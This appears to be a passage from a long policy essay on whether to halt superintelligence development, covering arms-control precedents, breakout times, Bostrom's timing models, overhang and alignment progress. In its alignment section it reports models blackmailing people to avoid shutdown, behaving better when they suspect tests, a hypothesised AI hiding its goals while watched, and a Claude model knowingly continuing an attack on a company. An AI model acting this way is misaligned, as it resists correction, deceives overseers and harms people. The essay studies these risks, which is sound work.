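In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is part of the reason. Its members accept inspections of their uranium and plutonium, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Many also rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, so they have less need of their own. Bitter rivals can cooperate when they share a fear, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War when both pushed for the treaty because neither wanted more nuclear powers.

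The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has also failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors missed until after the 1991 Gulf War. Its discovery led to wider inspection powers. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

A ban on superintelligence would put its heaviest burden on the United States and China, the two countries closest to building one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided doing this to the leading powers by letting the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. But a ban on superintelligence would not require either country to give up a weapon it already had, which is usually much harder than not acquiring one.

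The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspection system. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for looking after the treaty, violated it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

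The United States closed its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it to. This failed to get the Soviet Union to stop, partly because the Soviet side did not believe it. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later defected, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. A state that stops has to prove that it has stopped, or its rival may act as if it were still racing.

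Scientists have also agreed to pause their own research. In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked researchers to put off certain experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another, for fear of creating dangerous new microbes. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules.

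That pause was easy to keep. It lasted about seven months and covered a short list of experiments. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and hardly anyone expected to get rich from it soon. The pause could also end once researchers had containment they trusted. The Asilomar rules matched each class of experiment to a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities, and encouraged the use of bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A moratorium on superintelligence could not end this way unless somebody made containment or alignment dependable.

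AI companies have far more to lose from a pause than the gene-splicing researchers did in 1974. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, the product is already on sale, and nobody can agree on a short list of dangerous experiments. A voluntary pause might last weeks or months in these conditions, as OpenAI's did, but the 1974 case is weak evidence that one could last for decades.

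In another respect, superintelligence should be easier to renounce than a weapon. A government that secretly builds a nuclear bomb gains a weapon, but an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill the government that built it along with everybody else. Soviet officials had little reason to think that breaking the Convention would destroy the Soviet Union. However, everybody could see what a nuclear weapon did after Hiroshima, and there might be no such demonstration of superintelligence that people would survive. Some supporters of a pause expect a lesser accident, an "AI Chernobyl", to frighten governments into agreement, but a policy is unreliable if it depends on an accident that is serious enough to persuade governments yet still survivable.

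### Breakout time

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is a useful model because its designers assumed that Iran might one day break it. They focused on breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons an agreement would need to build what it bans. For Iran, this meant enriching enough uranium for one bomb. The deal cut Iran's centrifuges by about two-thirds and its stock of enriched uranium by 98%, which raised the estimated breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors would have noticed a breach within weeks, leaving other governments most of a year to respond.

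International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the nuclear deal. But after a change of government, the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. Good verification was not enough to save the agreement. A 20-year moratorium on AI would have to last through five American presidential elections.

The same design could apply to AI. Negotiators would have to work out how far a state could get, starting from the models, chips and methods the agreement left it, before the others could stop it. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. Suppose, for illustration, that it took 10²⁸ FLOP, 12 to 20 times the rough estimate for Astra, and that the chips ran at half speed.

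| H100-equivalents that the state takes over | Time to reach 10²⁸ FLOP | Time if better methods cut the requirement tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 6 years | About 8 months |
| 1 million | About 8 months | About 3 weeks |
| 5 million | Nearly 7 weeks | About 5 days |

These times leave out the research, preparation and failed attempts, so the actual times would be longer, perhaps much longer. They still point to a weakness in any agreement that lets countries keep their large data centres. A government with a quarter of the world's 20 million or so frontier AI chips on its territory could expel the inspectors and have all that computing power available the same day. The other side would know immediately but might have only weeks to react.

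Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by reducing the number of chips, replacing them with inference-only ones, or dividing them among sites in several countries so that no single government could seize them all. They could also require companies to delete the weights of their most capable models, so that anyone who broke the agreement would have to start from a weaker model. These measures would cost much more than monitoring, and governments would probably resist them.

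AI is a harder case than uranium because partial progress speeds up further progress. A model that can do AI research helps build its successor, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help enrich the other half. An agreement that permitted very capable models might therefore have a much shorter breakout time than an estimate based only on the number of chips. Estimates of breakout time would also be very uncertain, so a government that needed a year's warning would be wise to aim for two or three.

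### Making it costly to leave

Smaller countries would be the easiest to hold to an agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. It could pressure the rest with economic sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Because few countries can make advanced chips, export controls would hinder an AI project more than they have hindered most weapons programmes. Even countries that make no chips have some power. Aguirre wants every government to shut unsafe AI companies out of its market, which would hurt those that depend on customers abroad.

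Such tools are less effective against the two leading countries, the United States and China. China could retaliate against American sanctions by withholding minerals or manufactured goods, and no coalition of other countries could isolate the American economy. The Iran deal let any of several powers restore United Nations sanctions without the others being able to veto the move, but neither the United States nor China would easily accept such a rule against itself.

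A moratorium would also need stronger penalties as it succeeded. Suppose alignment research during the halt brought *q* down from 10% to 1%. At 10%, no government would want to race alone, but at 1%, racing alone would be worth 3.95, compared with 2 for staying in the agreement. A penalty worth 4 would be just enough to deter a cheater who had a 50% chance of being caught. The agreement would be weakest shortly before its members could safely end it, when a superintelligence looked almost controllable and the first country to build one could still win everything. The members would have to agree early about who would build the superintelligence and how they would share the benefits.

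Hendrycks and colleagues propose a harsher deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoiled training runs, then physically attack data centres if that failed. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already roughly in this position, because large data centres are vulnerable and no state could safely let a rival win.

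The threat of sabotage could support a halt where shared fear would not, because it would work even if governments disagreed about *q*. A state that thought a superintelligence was perfectly controllable would still have a strong reason to stop its rival from controlling one. If *q* were 1%, and a successful attack ended the project and left the racer 5 points worse off, racing alone would no longer be worthwhile once the attack had about a 28% chance of success.

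The threat has to be credible, however, and the attacker has to know when to carry it out. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. But a state would have to sabotage an AI project before the superintelligence existed, relying on intelligence reports about what was happening inside a building. It might misread an ordinary training run and start a needless war, or wait for certainty and act too late. The victim might also retaliate against cities rather than computers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states should tell one another in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres away from where people live.

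Past sabotage of nuclear programmes has mostly delayed them. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons programme. AI projects might similarly move to smaller, better-hidden sites, and an attack could not destroy model weights that somebody had already copied elsewhere.

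Sabotage would be less dangerous as a last resort within an agreement than as a substitute for one. Inspectors could reassure each side that a suspicious building was harmless, so fewer false alarms would lead to attacks. They could also identify which limit a cheater had broken, which would give other governments a reason to help enforce it. Without an agreement, each state would have to decide alone how much progress by its rival was too much.

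## Could a moratorium do more harm than good?

Even a moratorium that everyone obeyed would have drawbacks. The most serious is that people might die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured.

### Lives lost to delay

In a 2023 essay for Nautilus, Hunt and Yampolskiy compared building a superintelligence to Russian roulette with a live round in almost every chamber, and wrote that there was no hurry to do it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies that there is, because about 170,000 people die every day. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery that might kill them at once, but without which the disease will kill them before long.

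His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years of life when

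(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If a superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to 33%.

People could also wait while safety research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's next model, the death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the risk starts at *p* and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to wait is

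*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of success by five percentage points. It also means that one person in 40 dies before the launch, which costs the average person a little over one point. Waiting is clearly better. If the risk is 10%, a year's wait gains one point and costs more than two, so the model advises launching immediately.

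The table gives some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Most of these delays are much shorter than the decades that Scher and his MIRI colleagues would allow for. They also leave a lot of the risk in place. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the model is after nine years, when there is still a 19% chance that everyone dies.

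The model overstates the harm of a short delay. Its death rate of one in 40 a year would mean more than 500,000 deaths a day, about three times the real number. The real rate is about 0.75% a year because most people alive today are young enough to be in little danger for decades. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, using the real rate lowers the risk below which immediate launch is best in the model from 19% to about 6%. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, as many experts do, should then prefer to wait at least a while.

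The results also depend on how people value the future. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after a superintelligence would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best again.

Bostrom explicitly counts only people who are alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls this very uncharacteristic of a philosopher whose earlier work stressed the huge number of people who might live in the future. With a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, waiting becomes worthwhile in Bostrom's model once future generations together count for slightly more than everyone alive today. Bostrom earlier estimated that more than 10²³ future lives are possible, but *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* rejects that estimate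 as a reason for delay.

Other disasters could destroy humanity while it waits to build superintelligence, so caring about future generations does not mean waiting forever. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs those dangers against the risk from superintelligence. In the model, people should wait until another year of safety work adds less to the chance of success than that year's other dangers take away. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but this is far below 97%.

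Häggström also objects that Bostrom ignores consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* cites a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But a moratorium would also impose a gamble on people who had not agreed to it. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and many of them could not survive a long wait.

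A moratorium would lead to fewer deaths if other research produced the same cures. Scher and colleagues explicitly exempt narrow AI that does a specific, safe job, and the Future of Life Institute wants developers to build controllable AI tools instead of superintelligence. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough against ageing is, although his conclusion depends heavily on it.

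A moratorium would also cause economic losses. ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), a statement by the president of a technology-policy think tank, argues that more capable AI could raise productivity and lower costs for American families. It also argues that AI's benefits are "already tangible", but this is a weaker argument against a halt because existing models produce those benefits and the MIRI agreement would keep those models available. A halt would instead forgo the benefits of general-purpose models that nobody had yet trained, including many that would have been harmless.

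### Who would build it instead?

In November 2026, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it ever stopped believing that developers could do so safely.

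Amodei thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. On his view, a moratorium that only careful developers obeyed would be worse than none, because it would give careless ones the lead.

Amodei is especially worried about China. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January essay in which he called it the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". ITIF expects China to continue if the United States stops, and thinks an American ban would do nothing to remove the underlying risks.

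Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reply that nobody can yet make a superintelligence do what its builders intend, so it makes no difference who builds it (*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on their book's website).

The two sides can agree that a careful developer is less likely to lose control of a superintelligence and still disagree about whether care reduces the risk enough to justify racing. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of losing control and a careless one has a 40% chance. Giving the careless developer the lead would add 30 percentage points to the risk. If the chances were 95% and 99%, it would add only four percentage points.

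The fear of an authoritarian superintelligence also assumes that the regime could control it, so this objection to a moratorium is strongest if alignment turns out to be fairly easy. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* responds to the same fear by arguing that a government that represses its own people does not necessarily threaten other countries. That is true, but it is not very reassuring if that government might gain overwhelming military power.

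Amodei has promised to stop if safety proves impossible, but Anthropic would be the judge of that. Häggström complains that Amodei, in his January essay, dismissed theoretical arguments for catastrophe by appealing to his experience of building AI, without explaining in detail what that experience had taught him. Outsiders therefore can't tell what evidence would change his mind.

The objection about losing the lead applies mainly to a halt by one country or a few companies. A moratorium that bound China as well would not give China the lead, although a secret Chinese project still could. Whether China would agree, and keep its word, is the question of *Would rival states and companies agree to stop, and keep to it?*

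A moratorium in one country could also do harm even if no foreign rival benefits. Bostrom warns that a ban with an exemption for national security would move AI work from civilian companies to the military, where it would be less open and more focused on destructive uses.

### What builds up during a pause

Suppose governments ban large training runs for five years, but factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods. When the ban ends, the first developer to train a new model can use the accumulated chips and methods, and AI might improve in one jump by as much as it would otherwise have in five years. People call this stored-up potential an overhang.

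The size of the jump depends on what the moratorium covers. The table assumes, for illustration, that the number of chips doubles every year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. The second column shows how much larger the biggest training run could be after five years, counting gains from better methods as extra compute.

| What continues during the pause | Possible jump after five years |
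|---|---|
| Neither chip production nor research | None |
| Chip production | 32 times |
| Research | 243 times |
| Both | Nearly 7,800 times |

Without a pause, developers could have reached the same point in five yearly steps, each about six times larger than the last. Bostrom thinks a single jump after a pause would be riskier because people would have had no chance to learn from the weaker systems in between. In his most extreme scenario, the pause lasts until a superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody can govern it.

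Even in the table's worst case, an overhang only brings AI to the level it would have reached without the pause. In practice, AI would probably fall short of that level, because investors buy fewer chips when nobody may use them to train new models. The pause would also give people five more years to prepare. Whether the extra time makes up for the sudden jump in capabilities depends on how much safety research can be done only on more capable systems.

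Governments could avoid most of the jump by ending the moratorium gradually. If they raised the compute limit sixfold each year, developers would still go through the intermediate steps. But inspectors would have to stay for years after the halt officially ended, when companies would most want them gone.

The MIRI agreement would restrict research to stop methods from improving, but it would let factories keep making AI chips for monitored sites, and those chips would make the jump larger. The hardwired pause deals with chips better because factories would stop making those that can train frontier models. Sanders and Casar's bill would do less to limit the jump. Their summary includes export controls but no limit on how many chips companies may make, and researchers could keep improving methods in training runs below the bill's threshold.

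### Safety research without new models

Some safety research may require the systems that a moratorium forbids. Bostrom argues that before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work. Once they have AGI, they can test it in confined conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point, with rapid progress at first and slower progress later.

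In one of Bostrom's illustrations, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that. At these rates the risk nearly halves within 16 months, a reduction that would take more than 12 years at a steady 5% a year. He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should move quickly to AGI and then pause before they deploy it fully, usually for months or a few years.

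If the windfall is real, an early moratorium wastes time that would be worth much more later. But Bostrom assumed these rates to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them. The plan also requires researchers to contain a possibly misaligned system while they study it, which could be reasonable for a human-level system but far less so for a superintelligence.

Timing is another difficulty. In this illustration, if the risk is 20% when AGI arrives, the model's recommended pause is 1.3 years. But Bostrom estimates that any lead the front-runner has today is only a few months. A company that paused alone would be overtaken long before it had collected the whole windfall. Its rivals would have to agree to pause too, at the moment when the prize seemed closest.

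Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before anyone trains a dangerous model whose use governments would also have to control. They point out that developers have not solved much easier problems in existing models, such as stopping users from tricking them into giving forbidden answers. Safety researchers could work on those problems for years without a more capable model. The objection would become more serious later in a moratorium, once researchers had learned most of what they could from existing models. One suggested condition for lifting the MIRI agreement's restrictions is a cautious AI development project under global monitoring, which would let researchers study stronger systems before companies could build them freely.

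### Surveillance and power

Whoever enforces a moratorium gains power. Bostrom worries that a strong control apparatus could make the future more totalitarian. Governments would know who owned large numbers of chips, watch researchers with certain skills, and decide which projects could go ahead. An official could use those powers against a political opponent or a company that refused to pay a bribe.

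Bostrom thinks the danger depends on the kind of pause. A leading company that slows down alone needs no enforcement, and its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more bureaucracy and a greater risk that leaders use AI to seize power. An international ban could reduce that risk if it also covered military projects, but a tightly enforced ban would stop AI development everywhere, even if the ban turned out to be a mistake. A loosely enforced one would leave development to the countries and secret programmes least willing to cooperate.

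Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse parts of their agreement, but think racing would concentrate power much more. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. Amodei partly shares this worry. In the essay quoted by Axios, he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

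This is a good reply to people who expect alignment to succeed, since they are the ones who should worry about who gives a superintelligence its orders. It is less persuasive about the design of the MIRI agreement. The agreement's governing council would start with only the United States and China, which would together decide what the rest of the world could build. That spreads power more widely than leaving it with a single company, but a government in Africa or South America might still see it as two rich countries keeping control of a technology everyone else needs.

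Safeguards would help, and Scher and colleagues suggest three: narrow legal powers, openness about how officials use them, and decisions that need the consent of several countries. Acting early would also limit the surveillance, because better AI methods might eventually make home computers worth monitoring too (see *How long would a limit on computing power hold?*).

A moratorium could also outlast its purpose. Bostrom suggests that people might keep postponing superintelligence, as a swimmer at the edge of a cold pool keeps deciding to jump in a minute later. If leaders are always healthy enough to expect several more decades of life, each new generation of them will have reasons to wait.

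### Is it too early?

ITIF considers many of the worst risks "speculative" and argues that a sweeping ban would give up real benefits because of predictions about what AI might become. It prefers to continue safety research, testing and security work alongside the development of more capable systems.

The risks are predictions because nobody has built superintelligence. But it has become harder to argue that superintelligence is too distant to worry about. Axios reported that on the day Sanders announced his bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". According to the Future of Life Institute, leading experts believe that superintelligence is less than ten years away.

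Company leaders benefit when people think their products are powerful, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban. AGI also falls short of superintelligence. Even so, Anthropic's models already outperform people at some of the work of speeding up AI training. Independent tests show no recent acceleration, which is a reason to doubt the shortest forecasts but not to assume that superintelligence is decades away.

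The objection that a ban is needless also conflicts with the objection that delay causes deaths. If superintelligence is 50 years away, banning it now saves nobody from it but delays no cures this decade. A ban would do great harm if a superintelligence could cure most diseases in five years, but then it would hardly be needless. ITIF can avoid this conflict because it mainly defends the useful systems that developers would build on the way to superintelligence. Its objection is therefore stronger against a pause on all advanced AI than against a ban on superintelligence.

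Stopping too early could still backfire. Bostrom warns that people might decide that an early pause had been pointless and refuse another one later, when it would do more good. Scher and colleagues think waiting is riskier, because chips would spread and governments might build secret data centres. Starting with a register of chips and a plan for inspections would reduce both risks. These measures cost little compared with a halt and would let governments stop much faster if they decided to.

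### Which problems could better design solve?

Any effective moratorium would delay whatever good a superintelligence could do, deprive safety researchers of stronger systems to study, and give somebody the power to enforce it. Better design, such as exceptions for medical AI, can reduce these harms but cannot remove them. If superintelligence turned out to be much further away than expected, even a well-designed moratorium would have done some of this harm without any benefit.

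The other objections depend on how the moratorium is designed. Careless builders gain the lead only if the moratorium fails to bind them. A dangerous overhang develops only if chips or methods keep improving and governments then lift the limits all at once. Clear conditions for ending a moratorium would make it less likely to become permanent by accident and, unlike a fixed end date, would let its length depend on evidence. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best policy is to launch sooner if the tests go well and later if they go badly.

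Sanders and Casar's bill has several of these flaws. It would pause development in the United States without waiting for China, leave chip production unrestricted, and ban superintelligence permanently, with no stated conditions for lifting the ban. The MIRI agreement avoids most of these flaws by including China, restricting research and suggesting conditions under which it would end. But it needs inspectors in many countries and legal limits on what researchers may study, so it would give governments much more power over AI than the bill would.

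## Is the choice only between preventing and containing?

People would not need to contain a superintelligence that shared their goals. So even if every method of containment would fail, it does not follow that people must never build superintelligence. The case for prevention also depends on the premise that developers will not solve alignment in time.

Researchers would have to find an alignment method before a misaligned superintelligence escaped. Developers would also have to know that the method had worked, because they would give a system that only seemed aligned the same freedom as one that was.

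### Will alignment arrive in time?

Jan Leike, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, is hopeful, mainly because of results from automated audits (Leike 2026, *Alignment is not solved*). In these audits, one AI model puts another in situations designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as an imminent shutdown, and a third model judges the result. Between May and November 2025, each new generation of Claude did better than the last. Simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which had included blackmailing people to avoid shutdown.

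A model might do well in an audit because it suspects it is being tested. Leike's team found and removed some training data that was making Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious. The finished model suspected tests much less and behaved much better, which suggests that the improvement was mostly real.

Results like these have changed some minds. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, who directs a research programme at a British government agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. He argues that models learn human values from their training text, and that AI improves gradually enough for developers to learn from many failures.

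Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Leike's, also thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned". But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that developers have not yet faced the difficult part. Today they can read what a model did and see whether it was wrong. They will lose that check once models do things too complex for people to follow.

Hubinger worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world. Suppose a company trains an AI to run a business for several years, and the training rewards it for gathering money and influence and for avoiding replacement. If the AI comes to want those things for their own sake, it has a reason to behave well while people are watching, so that nobody changes its goals. In early 2024, Hubinger estimated a 20–25% chance that such training would lead to catastrophe. He thinks developers have done very little of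 this training so far, so good results from today's models are weak evidence about its risks.

Leike concedes most of this. He writes that alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode" and that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. He hopes that a trustworthy AI of roughly human ability will work it out, an approach discussed in *Can containment measures stop a superintelligence from being built?*

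The 2026 incidents, which came after Leike's essay, fit both views. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model than the ones he praised, knowingly kept attacking a real company, so a good record on known kinds of misbehaviour did not ensure good behaviour in a new situation. But the newest Claude model stopped, as Leike's trend would predict.

Better behaviour may not be enough either. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that more capable models have been better aligned by several measures, but argues that the improvement is too small to match the rising stakes. If the frequency of misbehaviour halved each year while the damage per case tripled, the expected damage would still grow by 50% a year.

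Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, thinks people could probably solve alignment but will run out of time. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he gives the end of 2028 as his median date for when AI research will be fully automated. He doubts that human researchers working alone could solve alignment even in a decade, because a clever misaligned system would hide its faults until it was too late to correct them. This is a direct reply to Garriga-Alonso, since people can learn only from failures they notice and survive.

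The premise is therefore plausible but unproven. Someone who shares Dalrymple's estimate has much less reason to want a long halt than someone who shares Kokotajlo's. But even Dalrymple's 5% is above the roughly 3% at which racing alone stopped being worthwhile in the earlier game between two states.

Solving alignment would not remove the need for prevention either. Leike writes that it would be "pretty easy" to make an equally capable but evil version of Claude. A careless company could skip the alignment method, and a dictator could use it to make a superintelligence loyal to himself. Somebody would still have to stop them, although an aligned superintelligence might help.

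### Tools instead of agents

Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, meaning systems that don't combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks the danger comes from combining all three. A program that designs drugs better than any chemist but can do nothing else is a tool in this sense. So is a general assistant of ordinary ability that takes no step without a person's approval.

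Building only narrow tools worldwide would be a form of prevention, because a narrow tool is not a superintelligence. A system that was superhuman at everything but had no autonomy would be a superintelligence, much like the question-answering oracle in early containment proposals. Its owners would have to contain it by keeping it from acting on its own, and they would also have to decide whether to trust its answers.

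Making good tools does not stop a competitor from making something more dangerous, so Aguirre's plan includes hard caps on the compute that developers may use for training and inference. It would also impose strict liability, letting victims of a system that combined all three properties win damages without proving that the developer was negligent. Makers of more limited systems would get some protection from such claims.

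Autonomy may be the hardest property to keep out. Aguirre noted in his March 2025 proposal that autonomy lagged behind the other two, but by 2026 companies were using general-purpose agents for much of their programming. A developer can sometimes turn an assistant into an agent by letting it act on its own answers, without a large training run that inspectors might notice. Customers will often want this, because an assistant that waits for approval at every step is slower.

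Tool AI is best understood as a way to reduce the drawbacks of prevention, since medical tools might deliver some of the cures that a moratorium would delay. Aguirre also allows that humanity might later choose to build more powerful and independent systems, once it knows how to do so safely.

### One project for everyone

Governments could instead replace the race with a single international project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers of racing: a rival may overtake the leader, the contest may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI. If the United States and China jointly owned the project, neither would have to neglect safety to stay ahead of the other, and both would have less reason to fight.

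Proposals for international cooperation differ in who would take part. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) mentions a single international superintelligence project, alongside a global moratorium, as one of the furthest-reaching forms of cooperation, and discusses cooperation that includes China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies form a partnership to pool money for computing clusters that few companies can afford alone. Such a partnership might end the race among its members, but it would not end the race with China.

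Joint ownership does not make a superintelligence easier to control. Scher and colleagues reject building one now because an international body would know no more about alignment than AI companies do. A joint project would at least make containment easier while its systems were still fairly weak, because there would be one site to guard instead of many.

The project would also have to stop all other developers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a successful American national project would probably absorb friendly developers and block hostile ones. An international project would have to do the same on a larger scale, so it would need most of the chip tracking and inspections that a moratorium needs. Its members would then have to agree on who gives orders to the finished system.

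A joint project therefore depends on preventing others from building superintelligence and on containing or aligning the system it builds. It could still be a good way to end a moratorium, because an early promise to build the system together would reduce what anyone could gain by cheating in the final years, when the temptation is greatest.

### Stopping first, building later

The strategies can also follow one another. Governments could stop the race to build superintelligence, contain weaker systems while researchers learn to align them, and allow a superintelligence once that research had succeeded.

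The most detailed plan of this kind is *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries would first move almost all AI chips into data centres that both could inspect. They would then jointly raise a cap on AI capabilities, pausing in the mid-2030s when systems were about as capable as the best human experts.

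These systems would do alignment research in data centres with connections so slow that copying out their weights would take decades. Alexander says such barriers would not contain a true superintelligence, which is why nobody would build one at that stage.

A simple model shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that building a superintelligence now carries a 50% risk of catastrophe and that each year of preparation cuts the risk by a tenth. After ten years the risk is 50% × 0.9¹⁰, or about 17%. But a ten-year moratorium might not last. Let *h* be the chance that it fails in any given year, and suppose that a failure means somebody builds a superintelligence with no benefit from the preparation. If such an unprepared build carries a risk *L*, the total risk is

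(1 − *h*)¹⁰ × 17% + [1 − (1 − *h*)¹⁰] × *L*

| Yearly chance that the moratorium fails | Chance that it lasts ten years | Total risk if *L* is 50% | Total risk if *L* is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 17% | 17% |
| 5% | 60% | 31% | 39% |
| 20% | 11% | 47% | 64% |

The last column shows the results if the people who break a moratorium are more dangerous than today's developers, perhaps because they work in secret and in a hurry. In that case, a moratorium with a 20% yearly chance of failure is worse than building now.

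All these inputs are invented, so the model shows only that the leak rate, the danger of leaks and the speed of preparation matter. It can't be used to determine how dangerous superintelligence is or whether to support a moratorium.

If leaks are no more dangerous than building now, a moratorium cannot raise the total risk, however often it fails. If *L* is 70%, the ten-year moratorium raises the total risk once *h* is above about 9%. Slow preparation can also reduce or eliminate the moratorium's benefit. If each year of work cut the risk by only 2%, the total risk with *h* at 5% would be 45% for the less dangerous leaks and 53% for the more dangerous ones.

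In the model, a moratorium that fails in its ninth year wastes everything researchers learned in the first eight, which is a harsh assumption. If the people who broke the moratorium used all the safety research completed by then, the 47% in the table would fall to 36% and the 64% to 50%. Publishing safety research as it appears would therefore help, provided that the people breaking the moratorium used any of it.

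### What would change the leak rate?

Alexander gives three reasons against prolonging a halt: agreements tend to collapse, some chips will stay hidden, and better technology will let people do more with those chips. If he is right, *h* would rise with time, and the later years of a moratorium would be worth less than the model implies.

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of the world's roughly 20 million chips would be about 300,000, three times the number that trained GPT-6 Astra. The project calculates that a secret programme using those chips would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but the time needed depends on how quickly training methods improve.

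Kokotajlo prefers Plan A to a complete shutdown partly because of such programmes. If the open projects keep advancing slowly, they can stay ahead of a hidden one, which would eventually catch up under a shutdown. He also doubts that a shutdown would last, but says he might change his mind if it proved more politically feasible. Supporters of a shutdown can reply that the open projects would produce ideas that the hidden one could steal, which Kokotajlo admits.

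Plan A would make such theft easier because it requires developers to publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo expects this to speed up safety research and expose dangerous practices. A critic who responded to AI Futures Project's announcement fears that publication would also spread a training method efficient enough to produce a superintelligence on modest hardware. In the model's terms, the same policy could speed up preparation and make leaks more frequent.

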